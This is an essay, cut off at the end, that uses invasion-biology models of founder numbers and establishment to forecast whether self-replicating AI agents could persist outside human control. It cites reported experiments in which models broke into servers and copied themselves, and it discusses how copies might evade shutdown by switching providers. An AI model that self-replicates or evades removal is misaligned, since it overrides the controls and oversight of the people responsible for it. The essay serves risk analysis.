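# Predicting whether self-replicating AI agents would establish and persist in the wild

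## What it takes for an introduced population to establish

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. Such agents exist in test networks. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research reported that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, broke into a vulnerable server, installed themselves on it and started a copy that did the same to the next target. For a population to last, copies must also keep running long enough to produce more than one successor each on average, even though servers cost money and people delete software they do not want.

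Invasion biologists, who study species that people carry outside their native range, have worked on the same question for plants and animals. They have found that most introduced species fail to establish. *Establishment*, a US National Academies review chapter on introduced plants, insects and plant diseases, estimates that 10% of introduced insect species become established. The rate is about 33% for insects that specialists choose and release to control a pest. Such a figure is called a base rate, which is the share of all introduced candidates that establish or, depending on what is being forecast, cause harm. Base rates matter when screening candidates in advance because the rarer the true invaders are, the lower a test's positive predictive value, which is the share of candidates flagged as dangerous that really are.

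### The stages of an invasion

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged a scheme used by botanists with one used by zoologists. The merged framework has four stages, each with its own barriers, and the *invasion stages* entry in the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity body, now follows it. Transport takes organisms across the geographical barrier around their native range. Introduction is their arrival outside that range or the place where people kept them, and a cage or fence can still stop them at this stage. Establishment occurs when the population sustains itself without further arrivals, which requires individuals to survive and reproduce. Spread is growth into new places. It requires a means of dispersal and survival in surroundings less and less like the release site, so a spreading population in effect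 has to establish repeatedly.

A population can fail at any of these barriers, even after passing earlier ones. The budgerigar, an Australian parrot, has failed in several ways. Birds that escape from British cages do not survive long. On Tresco, an island off Cornwall, a free-flying flock lived and bred from 1972 to 1975, but apparently only because people gave it food and shelter. Blackburn and colleagues class it as reproducing but not self-sustaining. In Florida the species established, spread quite widely, and then declined for unknown reasons.

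Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next because the stages require different things. An individual needs hardiness to survive a sea voyage, but establishment depends on the whole population. Even if every bird in a flock can breed, the flock will disappear if deaths exceed births over the years. One failed introduction also does not show that a species cannot establish. Starlings established in New York after earlier releases there had failed. Blackburn and colleagues therefore recommend studying what carries a species through a stage by comparing the species that passed it with those that reached the same stage and failed. They leave harm out of their scheme because a species can do damage without establishing, as a single fox did on Garden Island in Western Australia.

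Applied to AI agents, the scheme separates events that are easy to confuse. The captivity barrier corresponds to the controls of whichever company or person runs the agent, and it hardly exists for an open-weight model. An agent that gets past those controls and makes one working copy has reproduced once in the wild. If its owner keeps paying for the servers, or an experimenter supplies the machines it moves to, it still depends on human support, as the Tresco budgerigars did.

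### The founder model

Small populations can die out by chance even when they would be expected to grow on average. The National Academies give the example of ten animals, each with a 20% chance of living long enough to breed. The probability that all ten die before breeding is about 11% in any one year. With fifty animals, it is below 0.002%.

The simplest model of establishment gives every individual a constant rate of reproduction, b, and a constant rate of death, d. Let q be the probability that the line descending from one founder eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to the founder is either death, with probability d/(b + d), or reproduction, with probability b/(b + d). Death ends the line. Reproduction leaves two individuals, each at the head of a line of its own, and both lines must fail, which happens with probability q². Hence:

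q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. If b is no greater than d, the line is certain to die out. If b exceeds d, it dies out with probability d/b, and the lines of N independent founders all die out with probability (d/b)^N. *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (2015) derives this formula from a more general theorem about birth and death processes.

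With a birth rate b = 1.2 and a death rate d = 1, a single founder's line dies out with probability 1/1.2, or 83%, so it establishes 17% of the time. Ten founders all fail with probability 0.83 to the tenth power, about 16%, so they establish 84% of the time. The individuals and the place are identical in both cases, so the difference comes only from the number of founders.

The ratio b/d is the reproduction number, the average number of new copies one copy produces before it is lost. In their review of extinction models, Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, treat a value of one as the threshold: below it, a population shrinks to nothing. The formula above gives these chances for a few values:

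| Reproduction number | One founder establishes | Ten founders establish | Founders needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |
| 1.05 | 5% | 39% | 62 |
| 1.2 | 17% | 84% | 17 |
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

When each agent makes fewer than one copy of itself on average, extra founders only delay extinction. At 0.9 copies per agent, each founder still leaves an average of nine descendants before its line dies out, and those descendants can do harm. Just above one, whether the population establishes depends mostly on the number of founders. At two, founders beyond the first handful make little difference.

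Invasion biologists define propagule pressure as the total number of individuals released together with the number of separate releases. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) pooled the field's studies of propagule pressure in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* and found that establishment depended most critically on the number of individuals released when that number was between 10 and 100.

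A population's size is a poor guide to whether its reproduction number exceeds one. *Probability, parameters, and duration of immigration and extinction in microbial communities*, which applies the same model to microbes, includes the borderline case in which births and deaths are equally likely. In that case, a single founder has a one in a hundred chance of growing to a population of a hundred, even though its line is certain to die out eventually. A hundred copies of a program could therefore come from one introduction that grew by chance while many others died out.

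### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that founders live and die independently, that b and d stay constant, and that small populations have no special disadvantage. Real introductions violate all three assumptions, some of them badly.

Establishment rates vary with environmental match, which is how closely conditions at the new site resemble those where the organism already thrives. Duncan (2016), in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*, tested this on dung beetles that Australia's national science agency released between 1969 and 1984 to break down cattle dung. The paper uses the founder formula in another notation, in which N founders establish with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N if each has a chance p of leaving a surviving line. For one species, *Onthophagus gazella*, p seems to have been either very high or very low depending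 on the site. All 37 releases failed where the wettest quarter of the year averaged below 15°C, and all 172 succeeded where it averaged above 25°C. Releases ranged from 53 to 7,380 beetles, but their size explained almost none of the variation in success.

A second species, *Onitis alexis*, followed the simple formula more closely. Duncan estimated an average p of 0.0019, with little variation between sites. At exactly that value, a release of 60 beetles would establish about 11% of the time and a release of 2,000 about 98%. Duncan counted a release as successful if beetles were present at the last visit, on average a little over four years later, so some of the successful populations may have died out since. Such losses are unlikely to erase a contrast as sharp as 0 out of 37 against 172 out of 172.

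Unsuitable sites also limit how much releasing more individuals can help. If a population cannot establish at half of all sites, releases at randomly chosen sites will succeed at most half the time, however large they are. Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying invasion risk*, added variation between sites to the founder model and concluded that unfavourable environments are often the major cause of failure.

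Founders' fates also stop being independent when conditions change over time. A hard winter hits every founder in a field at once, so ten founders there have a lower chance of establishing a population than the formula predicts. In computer simulations by the ecologist Grevstad, which the National Academies describe, many small releases do better than one large one when conditions vary widely, because some of them miss the bad years. A single large release does better if conditions are steady and small populations are at a disadvantage.

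That handicap is the Allee effect, in which growth per individual is lower when a population is small, usually because mates are hard to find. Parasitic wasps released against crop pests, for instance, scattered so thinly that many females never mated, and unmated females of such species produce only sons. If the effect is strong enough, a population below a critical size shrinks on average, even at a site where a larger one would grow. Drake and Lodge (2006), in *Allee Effects, Propagule Pressure and the Probability of Establishment*, found that the curve relating the number of founders to the chance of establishment can then take various shapes, depending also on how fast new individuals arrive. They suggest that Allee effects may also explain why some introduced species remain unnoticed or harmless for years before they spread.

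AI agents may not have an Allee effect, since a program that copies itself needs no mate. They would have one if copies pooled their earnings or restarted one another after a crash, because each copy would then do worse when there were few others. But a small population also has an advantage, because a handful of copies attracts less attention than a million. The death rate may well rise as the population grows large enough for people to organise against it.

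An established population can still die out. Persistence is survival over time, including under attempts at removal, and eradication is the removal of every individual or copy from an area, with no source of return. In models that include crowding, a population eventually goes extinct with probability one, but the time this takes varies. Ovaskainen and Meerson report that in a stable environment the average time to extinction grows exponentially with the number of individuals the place can support, so large populations practically never die out by chance. When the environment swings strongly, that time grows much more slowly with population size, and large populations become vulnerable too.

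### Two kinds of AI replicator

The AI literature approached the subject through agents' abilities. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a report from the AI testing organisation METR, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a set of four abilities: making money, turning resources into computing power, installing and improving oneself on new systems, and changing strategy when the current one fails. They did not require an agent to be able to steal its own weights, so that the threshold would remain useful after a leak or theft. They judged the agents of 2023 far from reaching it.

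Replication evaluations test whether an agent can carry out some or all of the steps of copying and sustaining itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, groups its tasks into obtaining weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto computers, and persistence. In the founder model, a success at copying shows that b is above zero under test conditions, but establishment depends on whether b exceeds d outside the test.

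Both rates depend on what the agent has to copy. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up an AI model. The scaffold is the software, instructions and memory files around the model that let it act as an agent. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the word for every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output. A weight-carrying replicator copies both the weights and the scaffold to the new machine and runs the model there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts only this case as self-replication, because it requires a complete replica with weights, application code and runtime environment. A scaffold-only replicator copies the scaffold but not the weights, and its copy sends requests over the internet to a model that a company hosts.

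*Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, shows how much the two loads differ in size. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, the files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, and the rest of the framework is free to download. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, some twenty million times as much. At the same two bytes per parameter, the smallest model in Palisade's experiment, with 27 billion parameters, still needs about 54 gigabytes. Experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. The receiving machine must also be powerful enough to run the model, which rules out most computers.

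In one borderline case, Palisade also tested Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights Anthropic keeps private, and gave it the weights of the open-weight model Qwen to install. Claude did the break-in, but the model it installed was Qwen, so further replication depended on what Qwen could do.

A scaffold-only replicator can run on almost any rented server, so its b is potentially high. But every copy needs an account with a model provider and a way to pay for it, and if all the copies use the same provider, that company can cut them off together once it learns to recognise them. A thousand copies that share a provider therefore have a chance of establishing much closer to that of one founder than to that of a thousand independent founders. Weight-carrying copies can run on fewer machines, but somebody has to find and disable each of them separately. According to the post, this distinction should blur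 as open-weight models improve, because an agent that loses its provider could then switch to a model nobody can withdraw.

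## Birds released overseas: does the number released decide success?

The founder model predicts that, in a suitable place, releases of a hundred birds should establish populations far more often than releases of two. Nineteenth-century settlers unintentionally tested this by releasing birds overseas in very different numbers, for hunting, insect control and familiar birdsong. Ecologists still disagree about how much the number released determined the outcome.

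### A record that includes the failures

People notice introduced birds that thrive but often never learn of those that die out. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (Wang and Liu, 2021) drew on a worldwide database for 9,899 successful introductions of 247 species and 2,370 failures. The resulting 81% success rate probably reflects which introductions people recorded more than how often introductions succeed.

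New Zealand's record is better because the people who released the birds also recorded what happened to them. From the 1860s, settlers formed acclimatisation societies, which were subscription clubs for naturalising foreign animals and plants. The societies reported what arrived and what became of it, and in 1922 the naturalist George Thomson compiled their reports into a book. Nearly every later analysis relies on that book. In *Factors Affecting the Release, Establishment and Spread of Introduced Birds*, Duncan, Blackburn and Cassey (2006) counted 120 bird species released in New Zealand, of which 34 (28%) became established.

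The settlers took only 37 of Britain's 214 breeding species, mostly common and widespread ones that were easy to catch, and they favoured ducks and gamebirds. The record therefore covers a narrow range of birds, but it includes failed introductions as well as successful ones.

### What the New Zealand analyses found

Veltman, Nee and Crawley (1996), in *Correlates of Introduction Success in Exotic New Zealand Birds*, analysed 496 introduction events involving 79 species. Species were more likely to establish when people released more birds and released them more often. Nee (2002) called it surprising that biological differences between the species explained so little. Duncan (1997), in *The role of competition and introduction effort*, studied songbirds in four acclimatisation districts and found that the number of birds released and the number of releases could again account for the outcomes.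 Green (1997) used the largest single release for each of 47 species, instead of the total released, and reached a similar conclusion.

The 2006 review by Duncan and colleagues gives the plainest picture of the effect. They could estimate the total number released for 112 species:

| Birds released in total | Species | Established | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 62 | 1 | 2% |
| 21 to 100 | 23 | 7 | 30% |
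| More than 100 | 27 | 20 | 74% |

The one species that established from 20 birds or fewer was the cirl bunting, a small European songbird.

The number of birds released may not be the only cause of this large contrast. The biggest releases also tended to be the earliest. The median first release was in 1864 for species with more than 100 birds and in 1871 for those with 20 or fewer. Later arrivals faced more competitors and probably more predators, since introduced predators were spreading through the country. Duncan raised this problem for the songbirds in 1997. Earlier researchers had attributed to competition a pattern that release numbers might explain, and the two explanations were hard to separate. Settlers also released the most common British birds in the greatest numbers, and a bird may be common in Britain because it tolerates many kinds of habitat.

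By 2005 many ecologists thought the evidence was strong enough to generalise. In *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasion*, Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn proposed propagule pressure as a key reason why some introduced populations succeed and others fail. Few other explanations had held up consistently by then. Six of the ten bird studies they listed in support were about New Zealand.

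### Were successful birds simply released again?

In *A reassessment of the role of propagule pressure*, Moulton, Cropper and Avery (2011) challenged the heavy reliance on one country. They argued that the analyses had reversed cause and effect. Once a bird was doing well in one district, people elsewhere wanted it too, so the total number released kept rising after the species had established. People lost interest in species that died out quickly, so those totals stayed small.

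This objection could in principle account for the whole table. Suppose that each of the 20 successful species with more than 100 birds released had established from its first 20 birds. Those species would then all belong in the top row, which would have 21 successes among 82 species, while the bottom row would have no successes among its remaining seven. The true figures presumably lie somewhere between these and the published ones, but the totals alone are not enough to determine where.

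Veltman and colleagues had already reported that species released more often also had a higher chance of establishing per release, which fits the objection. If every release had the same independent chance of working, more releases would raise a species' overall chance of establishing but not its chance per release. Early success that prompted more releases would produce this pattern, but so would later shipments that rescued a struggling population, in which case the extra birds did help.

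The yellowhammer, another European songbird, is an example of what Moulton and colleagues had in mind. Pipek, Pyšek and Blackburn (2015), in *How the Yellowhammer became a Kiwi*, reconstructed its introduction from digitised newspapers and from the societies' letters, minutes and cashbooks. The Otago society released just 39 birds, eight in 1868 and 31 in 1871. By 1879 people were catching yellowhammers in Otago to stock Stewart Island, and later authors counted the 32 they caught as a fresh introduction to New Zealand.

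Moulton and colleagues also questioned the recorded numbers of birds released. For 26 of 42 songbird species, the totals that Veltman and colleagues used differed from those that Duncan used, although both drew mainly on Thomson. For skylarks, the two totals were 391 and 704. Duncan had counted 200 house sparrows at Wanganui because the ornithologist Walter Buller wrote in 1888 that an advertisement for a hundred pairs had succeeded. But twenty years earlier, Buller had reported that the advertisement brought in only four sparrows, which had nested.

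Random errors of this kind would tend to make a real effect look weaker. Counting birds that never reached the wild is more worrying, because it makes small releases look less successful than they were. Green left out ten songbird species that Duncan included, because there was evidence that nobody had released them. Most of the ten appear in Duncan's data as failures involving a handful of birds. Veltman and colleagues listed the nightingale as a failed introduction, although all but one of the birds died at sea and the last died soon after landing. Such entries cannot explain the whole contrast, because even if half of the 62 species in the top row of the table had never been released, the success rate would still be only one in 31, or 3%.

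For each successful species, Moulton and colleagues took the smallest total released in a district where it had established. They compared these totals with the largest total released in a district where each unsuccessful species had failed. Only two of their ten tests showed a clear difference, and they concluded that the record did not support the idea that the number released was important.

That comparison is too strict a test of whether the number released decides success. If success depends partly on luck, some small releases will work, and using each successful species' smallest total selects the luckiest cases. The comparison also treats districts on the same island as separate, although birds can fly between them. The redpoll, a small finch, counts as having established on the North Island from two birds released at Wellington, although the Auckland society released 209.

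Blackburn, Prowse and colleagues defended the original result in *Passerine introductions to New Zealand support a positive effect of propagule pressure* (2011), then addressed the direction of cause and effect in *Propagule pressure as a driver of establishment success* (2013). According to a further reply, *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* (2020), the 2013 work showed that success did not consistently lead to more releases, and that the number of founders still predicted success among birds released on a single occasion. The finding about single releases matters most, because success cannot have led to more releases when there was only one.

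Corrections on both sides have also improved the records. Pipek and colleagues found that one compiler had assumed an order for 108 yellowhammers was filled, when only 34 arrived. Pipek (2015) accepted that earlier researchers had been inconsistent about release numbers, but found that Moulton's group had credited the Otago society with birds released elsewhere in New Zealand or in other countries.

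### The effect outside New Zealand

In 2019 Moulton and Cropper extended the argument to 832 bird introductions worldwide, part of a larger dataset published by Sol and colleagues in 2012. They reported no relationship between founder number and success. One of their two analyses covered only releases of 2 to 10 birds, a range too narrow to show much. The other grouped all the introductions into 38 categories by release size, and the 2020 reply found errors in how they had handled the uncertainty in each category.

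The corrected analysis shows that releasing more birds helped, but much less than New Zealand's table suggests. A tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishing by about 1.4, or by about 2.6 after allowing for differences between bird families and between places. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) The effect grew after this adjustment partly because people released gamebirds in large numbers but most of those releases failed. Gamebirds made up almost half of the dataset.

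Small releases also succeeded more often worldwide than in New Zealand. In the lowest size category, 64 of 227 introductions (28%) succeeded, compared with the 2% of New Zealand species that established from 20 birds or fewer. Unrecorded failures outside New Zealand may explain some of that gap. Even so, it is unsafe to assume that a handful of founders will die out.

Cassey and colleagues used their pooled analysis to check whether New Zealand was a special case. Across 56 studies of plants and animals, the average effect corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between propagule pressure and success, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For New Zealand's birds, the correlation was about 0.63. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so New Zealand may be an unusually clear example of a general effect.

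### Experiments with insects and other animals

If an experimenter fixes the numbers in advance, success cannot have led to larger releases. Memmott and colleagues (2005) did this with an insect that feeds on broom, a shrub, by releasing it in groups of different sizes. The 2020 reply cites their work as one of several experiments in which larger groups established more often. The researchers knew how many insects they had released, so the historical disputes over dead, caged and relocated birds do not arise.

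Cassey and colleagues combined the raw data from 11 experiments in which researchers founded many populations with different numbers of animals and later counted the survivors. A tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishing by about 11 (plausible range 7 to 18.5). If ten founders had a 20% chance of establishing, a hundred would have about a 74% chance.

The founder model alone would predict 89% in that example. One likely reason for the gap is that founders in the same container do not live and die independently. Success was also easier in these experiments than in the wild, because a population only had to survive for a set period of more than one generation.

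Good conditions can make the number of founders almost irrelevant. In *Propagule pressure helps overcome adverse environmental conditions during population establishment*, researchers started laboratory populations with different numbers of fruit flies at different temperatures. Temperature had the largest influence overall. The number of flies hardly mattered at the best temperatures, but larger groups did better in the cold and, to a lesser extent, in the heat. This fits the founder model, in which extra founders add little once the reproduction number is high.

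### Which birds did better

The most discussed trait is the ability to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. A bird that can learn to eat new foods should survive better in a country where its usual ones are missing. Sol and Lefebvre (2000) tested this on birds released in New Zealand, using brain size and how often observers had seen each species feed in a new way. Both measures correlated with success. Sol, Duncan and colleagues (2005), in *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, then examined more than 600 introductions worldwide and found that species with large brains for their body size tended to establish more often.

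The result did not hold everywhere. In 2006, Duncan and colleagues reanalysed bird introductions to New Zealand with a fuller list of species and detected no relationship between relative brain size and establishment among the 46 species for which they had brain measurements. They suspected that earlier analyses had found effects of this and other traits because those analyses used incomplete lists of species.

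Wang and Liu measured behaviour more directly than brain size does, using published reports of birds eating new foods or trying new feeding techniques. Among their 247 species, the more innovative ones established more often, and each step on the innovation scale was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in a species' success rate. Of the factors they compared, only founder number had a larger effect. New techniques mattered somewhat more than new foods. Innovation was unrelated to brain size in the 144 species with data on both, so brain size looks like a poor proxy for flexibility. However, their success rates come from the database with few recorded failures, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

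The evidence that reproductive traits predict success is mixed. Among the 36 species for which Veltman and colleagues had birth and death rates, the successful ones had a higher ratio of births to deaths, as the founder model predicts. But Duncan and colleagues found no clear effect of clutch size, body mass or incubation time in New Zealand, and Wang and Liu found none for brood size. A high birth rate in a species' native range may be a poor guide to its balance of births and deaths elsewhere.

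Fast reproduction mattered more after establishment. In both New Zealand and Australia, the introduced birds that spread most widely tended to be small species that matured early and laid many eggs. A trait that only weakly predicts whether a population establishes can therefore be a better predictor of how far it spreads.

Veltman and colleagues found that migratory species were less likely to establish than sedentary ones released with similar effort, but the later New Zealand analysis by Duncan and colleagues found only a weak tendency in that direction. In that later analysis, the trait most clearly linked to establishment was how far a species' native range extends from north to south. Doubling that distance was associated with roughly twice the odds of establishing. When Duncan and colleagues tested all their variables together, only this distance and the number released still helped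 predict establishment. Species with large ranges probably tolerate a wider variety of conditions.

Because all these comparisons are among birds, they may understate how much the organism matters. Forsyth and Duncan (2001), in *Propagule size and the relative success of exotic ungulate and bird introductions*, compared birds and hoofed mammals, such as deer, introduced to New Zealand. For the same number released, the mammals were much more likely to establish.

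### Number against place

Blackburn and Duncan showed in 2001 that, in bird introductions worldwide, the destination affected whether birds established. Birds were more likely to establish when people released them near the middle of their natural range of latitudes, or within the region of the world they came from. In New Zealand, species whose native latitudes overlapped with the country's had about four times the odds of establishing, although this estimate is rough because there were so few successes.

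Redding and colleagues (2019) compared the effects of place, founder number and species traits across more than 4,000 introductions. Tim Blackburn, who worked on the study, wrote in The Conversation (*We studied 4,000 alien introductions to find out why some were successful*) that features of the location were the most important group of factors, especially human impacts on the environment, including other alien species that people had already introduced. The 2020 reply adds that founder number explained more than any other single factor. Both findings can be true because several features of a location can together outweigh founder number even if none does so alone.

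Across the 832 introductions, founder number explained about 12.5% of the variation in success. Adding the bird's order and family and the place of release raised that to roughly 48%, leaving about half unexplained. Someone who knew only the species would not know how many birds were released or where, which are two of the most useful facts about a release. Likewise, a forecast for a self-replicating AI agent has to cover how many copies start out, how often people release more, and what kind of machines they reach, as well as the agent's abilities.

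## Fishes in the Great Lakes: predicting invaders from their traits

The bird studies explain outcomes after a release, using facts such as how many birds people set free and where. A government deciding whether to let shops sell a new aquarium fish must predict the outcome before any release, when it knows most about the fish itself. In 2002, the biologists Cynthia Kolar and David Lodge reported in *Science* that a few traits of a fish could be used to predict, with 87 to 94% accuracy, what it would do in the North American Great Lakes.

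At the time, some biologists thought they already knew which traits make a species weedy, while others thought nobody could predict invasions at all. Kolar and Lodge argued that this pessimism came from looking for traits that hold for every kind of organism in every ecosystem. They studied only fish in the Great Lakes, and analysed establishment, spread and harm separately.

### How the models sorted fishes

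They listed 24 foreign fishes that had established in the lakes and 21 that people had introduced without success. For each species they gathered 25 facts from the literature: 13 about its life history (such as growth and egg size), 5 about its habitat needs, 6 about its history as an invader, and 1 about whether people used it.

The first method, discriminant analysis, gives each fish a score by multiplying each trait by a weight and adding up the results. It uses the weights that best separate the fishes that established from those that failed. Four traits were enough to separate the two groups. The fishes that established had grown closer to their adult length by age two, tolerated wider ranges of temperature and salinity, and more often had a history of invasion. One step up on the invasion-history scale added 1.46 to the score, about as much as tolerating a temperature range ten degrees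 wider.

The second method builds a classification tree, which works like a key for identifying wild flowers. The computer tries splitting the species at every possible cut-off for each trait and keeps the split that makes the outcomes within each group most alike. It splits each group again in the same way until further splits bring little improvement. To classify a new species, a person starts at the top of the tree, compares the species with the cut-off at each split, and reads the prediction at the end of the branch.

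The simplest tree has a single split. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advice for Screening-Level Risk Assessment Protocols for Nonindigenous Freshwater Organisms* (2014) describes one that Keller and colleagues published in 2007 for freshwater molluscs. The tree classes species with more than 162 offspring per female per year as nuisances and species with fewer as benign. A female zebra mussel can release hundreds of thousands of eggs in a year, so the tree correctly classes the species as a nuisance. Kolar and Lodge's tree for fishes had several splits, based on the coldest water a species can survive, the breadth of its diet and two measures of growth. A tree with more splits can pick up a trait that matters only in combination with another, but each split leaves fewer species on which to base the next.

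For the later stages, Kolar and Lodge compared only established fishes. They separated fast spreaders from slow ones, and fishes that people considered a nuisance from the rest.

| Outcome predicted | Traits in the model | Accuracy on the fishes used to build it | Accuracy on fishes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment (score) | Faster growth, wide temperature and salinity tolerance, history of invasion | 87% | 83% |
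| Establishment (tree) | Coldest water survived, breadth of diet, two measures of growth | 94% | 82% |
| Fast spread (score) | Slower growth, wide temperature tolerance, poor survival in warm water | 94% | 90% |
| Nuisance (score) | Small eggs, wide salinity tolerance, survival in colder water | 89% | 80% |

Both establishment models predicted that the monkey goby, a bottom-dwelling fish from the Black Sea region, would establish if it reached the lakes. The models for the later stages predicted that it would spread quickly and become a nuisance. The zander, a European relative of the perch, was also predicted to establish, but to spread slowly and cause little trouble.

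### Traits that help at one stage and not at the next

Fast-growing fishes were more likely to establish, but among established fishes, the slow-growing ones spread faster. This reversal could be an accident of a small sample, or it could result from how establishment filters species. A slow-growing fish that establishes anyway probably has some other advantage, such as tolerance of many temperatures, which may also help it spread.

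A trait can also stop being informative after establishment, because nearly every established species has it. Parental care strongly predicts whether a non-native fish will establish in Florida. But Lawson, Talbert and Hill (2025), in *Quantifying and Predicting the Spread of Established Non-Native Fishes in Peninsular Florida*, found that 30 of the 31 established species they analysed care for their young, so the trait cannot separate fast spreaders from slow ones.

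A single score for how invasive a species is would hide these differences. Scoring an AI agent's overall ability to replicate could have the same problem, because what helps the first few copies survive may not help a large population spread or escape removal.

### How much the accuracy figures prove

The highest figures come from testing the models on the same fishes that Kolar and Lodge used to build them. With 25 facts about 45 species, some traits will separate the species that established from those that failed by chance alone. When they refitted the model with some species left out and then predicted those species, its accuracy for establishment fell to 82 or 83%. That is still far better than the 53% they would get by predicting that every species establishes. But if they chose the traits using all the species and left some out only afterwards, even the lower figures are somewhat too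 high. The models for spread and harm use at most 24 species, so one more wrong prediction would lower their accuracy by at least four percentage points.

The reliability of the model's predictions also depends on what share of introduced species establish. Just over half of the 45 fishes Kolar and Lodge studied had established, which is probably a higher share than among all the fishes that ever escaped into the lakes, because failures often go unrecorded. Suppose the model is right 83% of the time both for fishes that will establish and for those that will not. In Kolar and Lodge's sample, about 85% of the fishes it predicts will establish would do so. If only one introduced species in ten establishes, that share falls to 35%. Kolar and Lodge pointed out this problem in their own work.

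Species that have not yet arrived are a harder test of the models. Kolar and Lodge applied theirs to fishes from the Black and Caspian seas and the surrounding rivers, because several invaders had recently reached the Great Lakes from that region in ships' ballast water. They found enough information on 66 of the region's 110 candidate fishes. The scoring method predicted that 24 would establish and the tree predicted 36, with 22 species on both lists. The two methods had been almost equally accurate on left-out fishes, but they gave different predictions for 16 of the new ones. Of the 22 species on both lists, the models predicted that five would both spread quickly and become nuisances: the monkey goby, the European perch, the Eurasian minnow, the Black Sea silverside and the tyulka, a small relative of the herring.

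Apparently, none of the five had established by the middle of the following decade. Snyder and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2014 with Russian-language sources that earlier studies had missed. According to Lake Scientist's *Updated Invasion Risk Assessment For Ponto-Caspian Fishes To The Great Lakes*, they kept all five on a watch list of possible future invaders and added five more. In *Are the Great Lakes at risk of new fish invasions*, MacIsaac, Beric and colleagues (2015) counted three fishes that had established through ballast water. Kolar and Lodge had already named three in 2002 (the ruffe, the round goby and the tubenose goby), so it seems no others had established that way since.

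This left the forecast untested, because it was about what would happen if the fishes arrived. MacIsaac and colleagues reassessed Snyder's ten candidates, taking into account how often ships could discharge ballast in the lakes and how much salt a fish would have to survive under current rules. They concluded that only one was likely to pose a high risk, because the fishes now seemed much less likely to reach the lakes.

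Kolar and Lodge also warned against relying on two of their predictions. Their models predicted that black carp would not establish in the lakes, and that silver carp would establish but would neither spread quickly nor become a nuisance. But silver carp were already spreading quickly through the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers, where they leap from the water and sometimes injure boaters. Black carp specialise in eating molluscs, which are abundant in the lakes. None of the fishes in the original data behaved much like either carp, so the models could not estimate how much those habits would matter.

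### Different waters, different traits

If the Great Lakes traits are common to invasive fishes in general, they should also favour invaders elsewhere. Marchetti, Moyle and Levine (2004), in *Invasive species profiling*, looked for them in California by comparing 49 foreign fishes that had established with 38 that had failed. Tolerance of poor or changeable water again favoured establishment. Parental care and a long lifespan did too, though neither appears in Kolar and Lodge's models.

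Results for the later stages had even less in common. In California, the fishes that reached the most river catchments tended to live for 9 to 16 years and were rarely plant-eaters. Marchetti and colleagues described these results as in stark contrast to those from the Great Lakes. Species with small native ranges were also more likely to establish in California, whereas birds with wide ranges did better in New Zealand.

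The number of fish released also predicted establishment. For successful species, Marchetti and colleagues counted only the fish that founded the first self-sustaining population. This avoids an objection made to the bird studies, that people had released more birds of some species because those species had succeeded. However, many of the fish numbers were rough estimates.

The northern pike established in a California reservoir without either of the advantages that should have helped it. It scatters its eggs without guarding them, and few individuals had been released. Marchetti and colleagues still found the profile useful because the pike's other traits, including its long life and broad tolerance, suggested that it would spread. They thought this justified eradicating it.

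The choice of statistical method can change the list of traits even for the same place. *Alien Fishes in California Watersheds* (2004), by the same three researchers, compared 45 hypotheses about California's fishes and found that physiological tolerance and the number released best predicted spread. Neither was in the main model of spread in their other paper, which concluded that the number released helped only with establishment.

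Howeth, Gantz and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Invasiveness of Species in Trade*, built new classification trees for the Great Lakes and used them to screen fishes sold for aquariums, garden ponds, food, bait and laboratories. Climate match, meaning how closely the climate of a species' native range resembled that of the lakes, predicted establishment on its own with 75 to 81% accuracy. A fish's diet and the number of eggs it produces predicted whether it would do harm, with 75 to 83% accuracy. The trees no longer included the growth rates and egg sizes used in the 2002 models. Because climate match alone did nearly as well as the earlier combinations of four variables, much of what those traits measured may have been how well a fish suited the local climate.

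In *Predicting invasiveness of freshwater fishes imported into North America* (2025), Howeth, Amjad and colleagues compared decision trees for four regions and concluded that no universal model predicts invasion. Their models predicted that 548 of the traded species could establish in California's Sacramento and San Joaquin river basins, but only five in the Mid-Atlantic region. Across regions, the establishment models used climate match or temperature tolerance as a predictor. Three of the four models of harm used whether the species had established elsewhere before.

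These disagreements affect the law. State, provincial and national governments around the Great Lakes have each developed their own screening tools, from expert opinion to machine learning. Keller (2026), in *Risk assessment for invasive species in the Laurentian Great Lakes Region*, reports that different tools can rate the same species very differently, and that many species are now banned in some jurisdictions but legal in others that share the same lakes.

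### What holds across animals and plants

In a 2008 review, Keith Hayes and Simon Barry examined whether any predictor works for all kinds of organisms. They collected 49 studies that together tested 115 characteristics in seven groups: birds, fishes, insects, mammals, plants, shellfish, and reptiles and amphibians. For each characteristic, they counted the independent data sets that linked it to success and checked whether any others contradicted that link.

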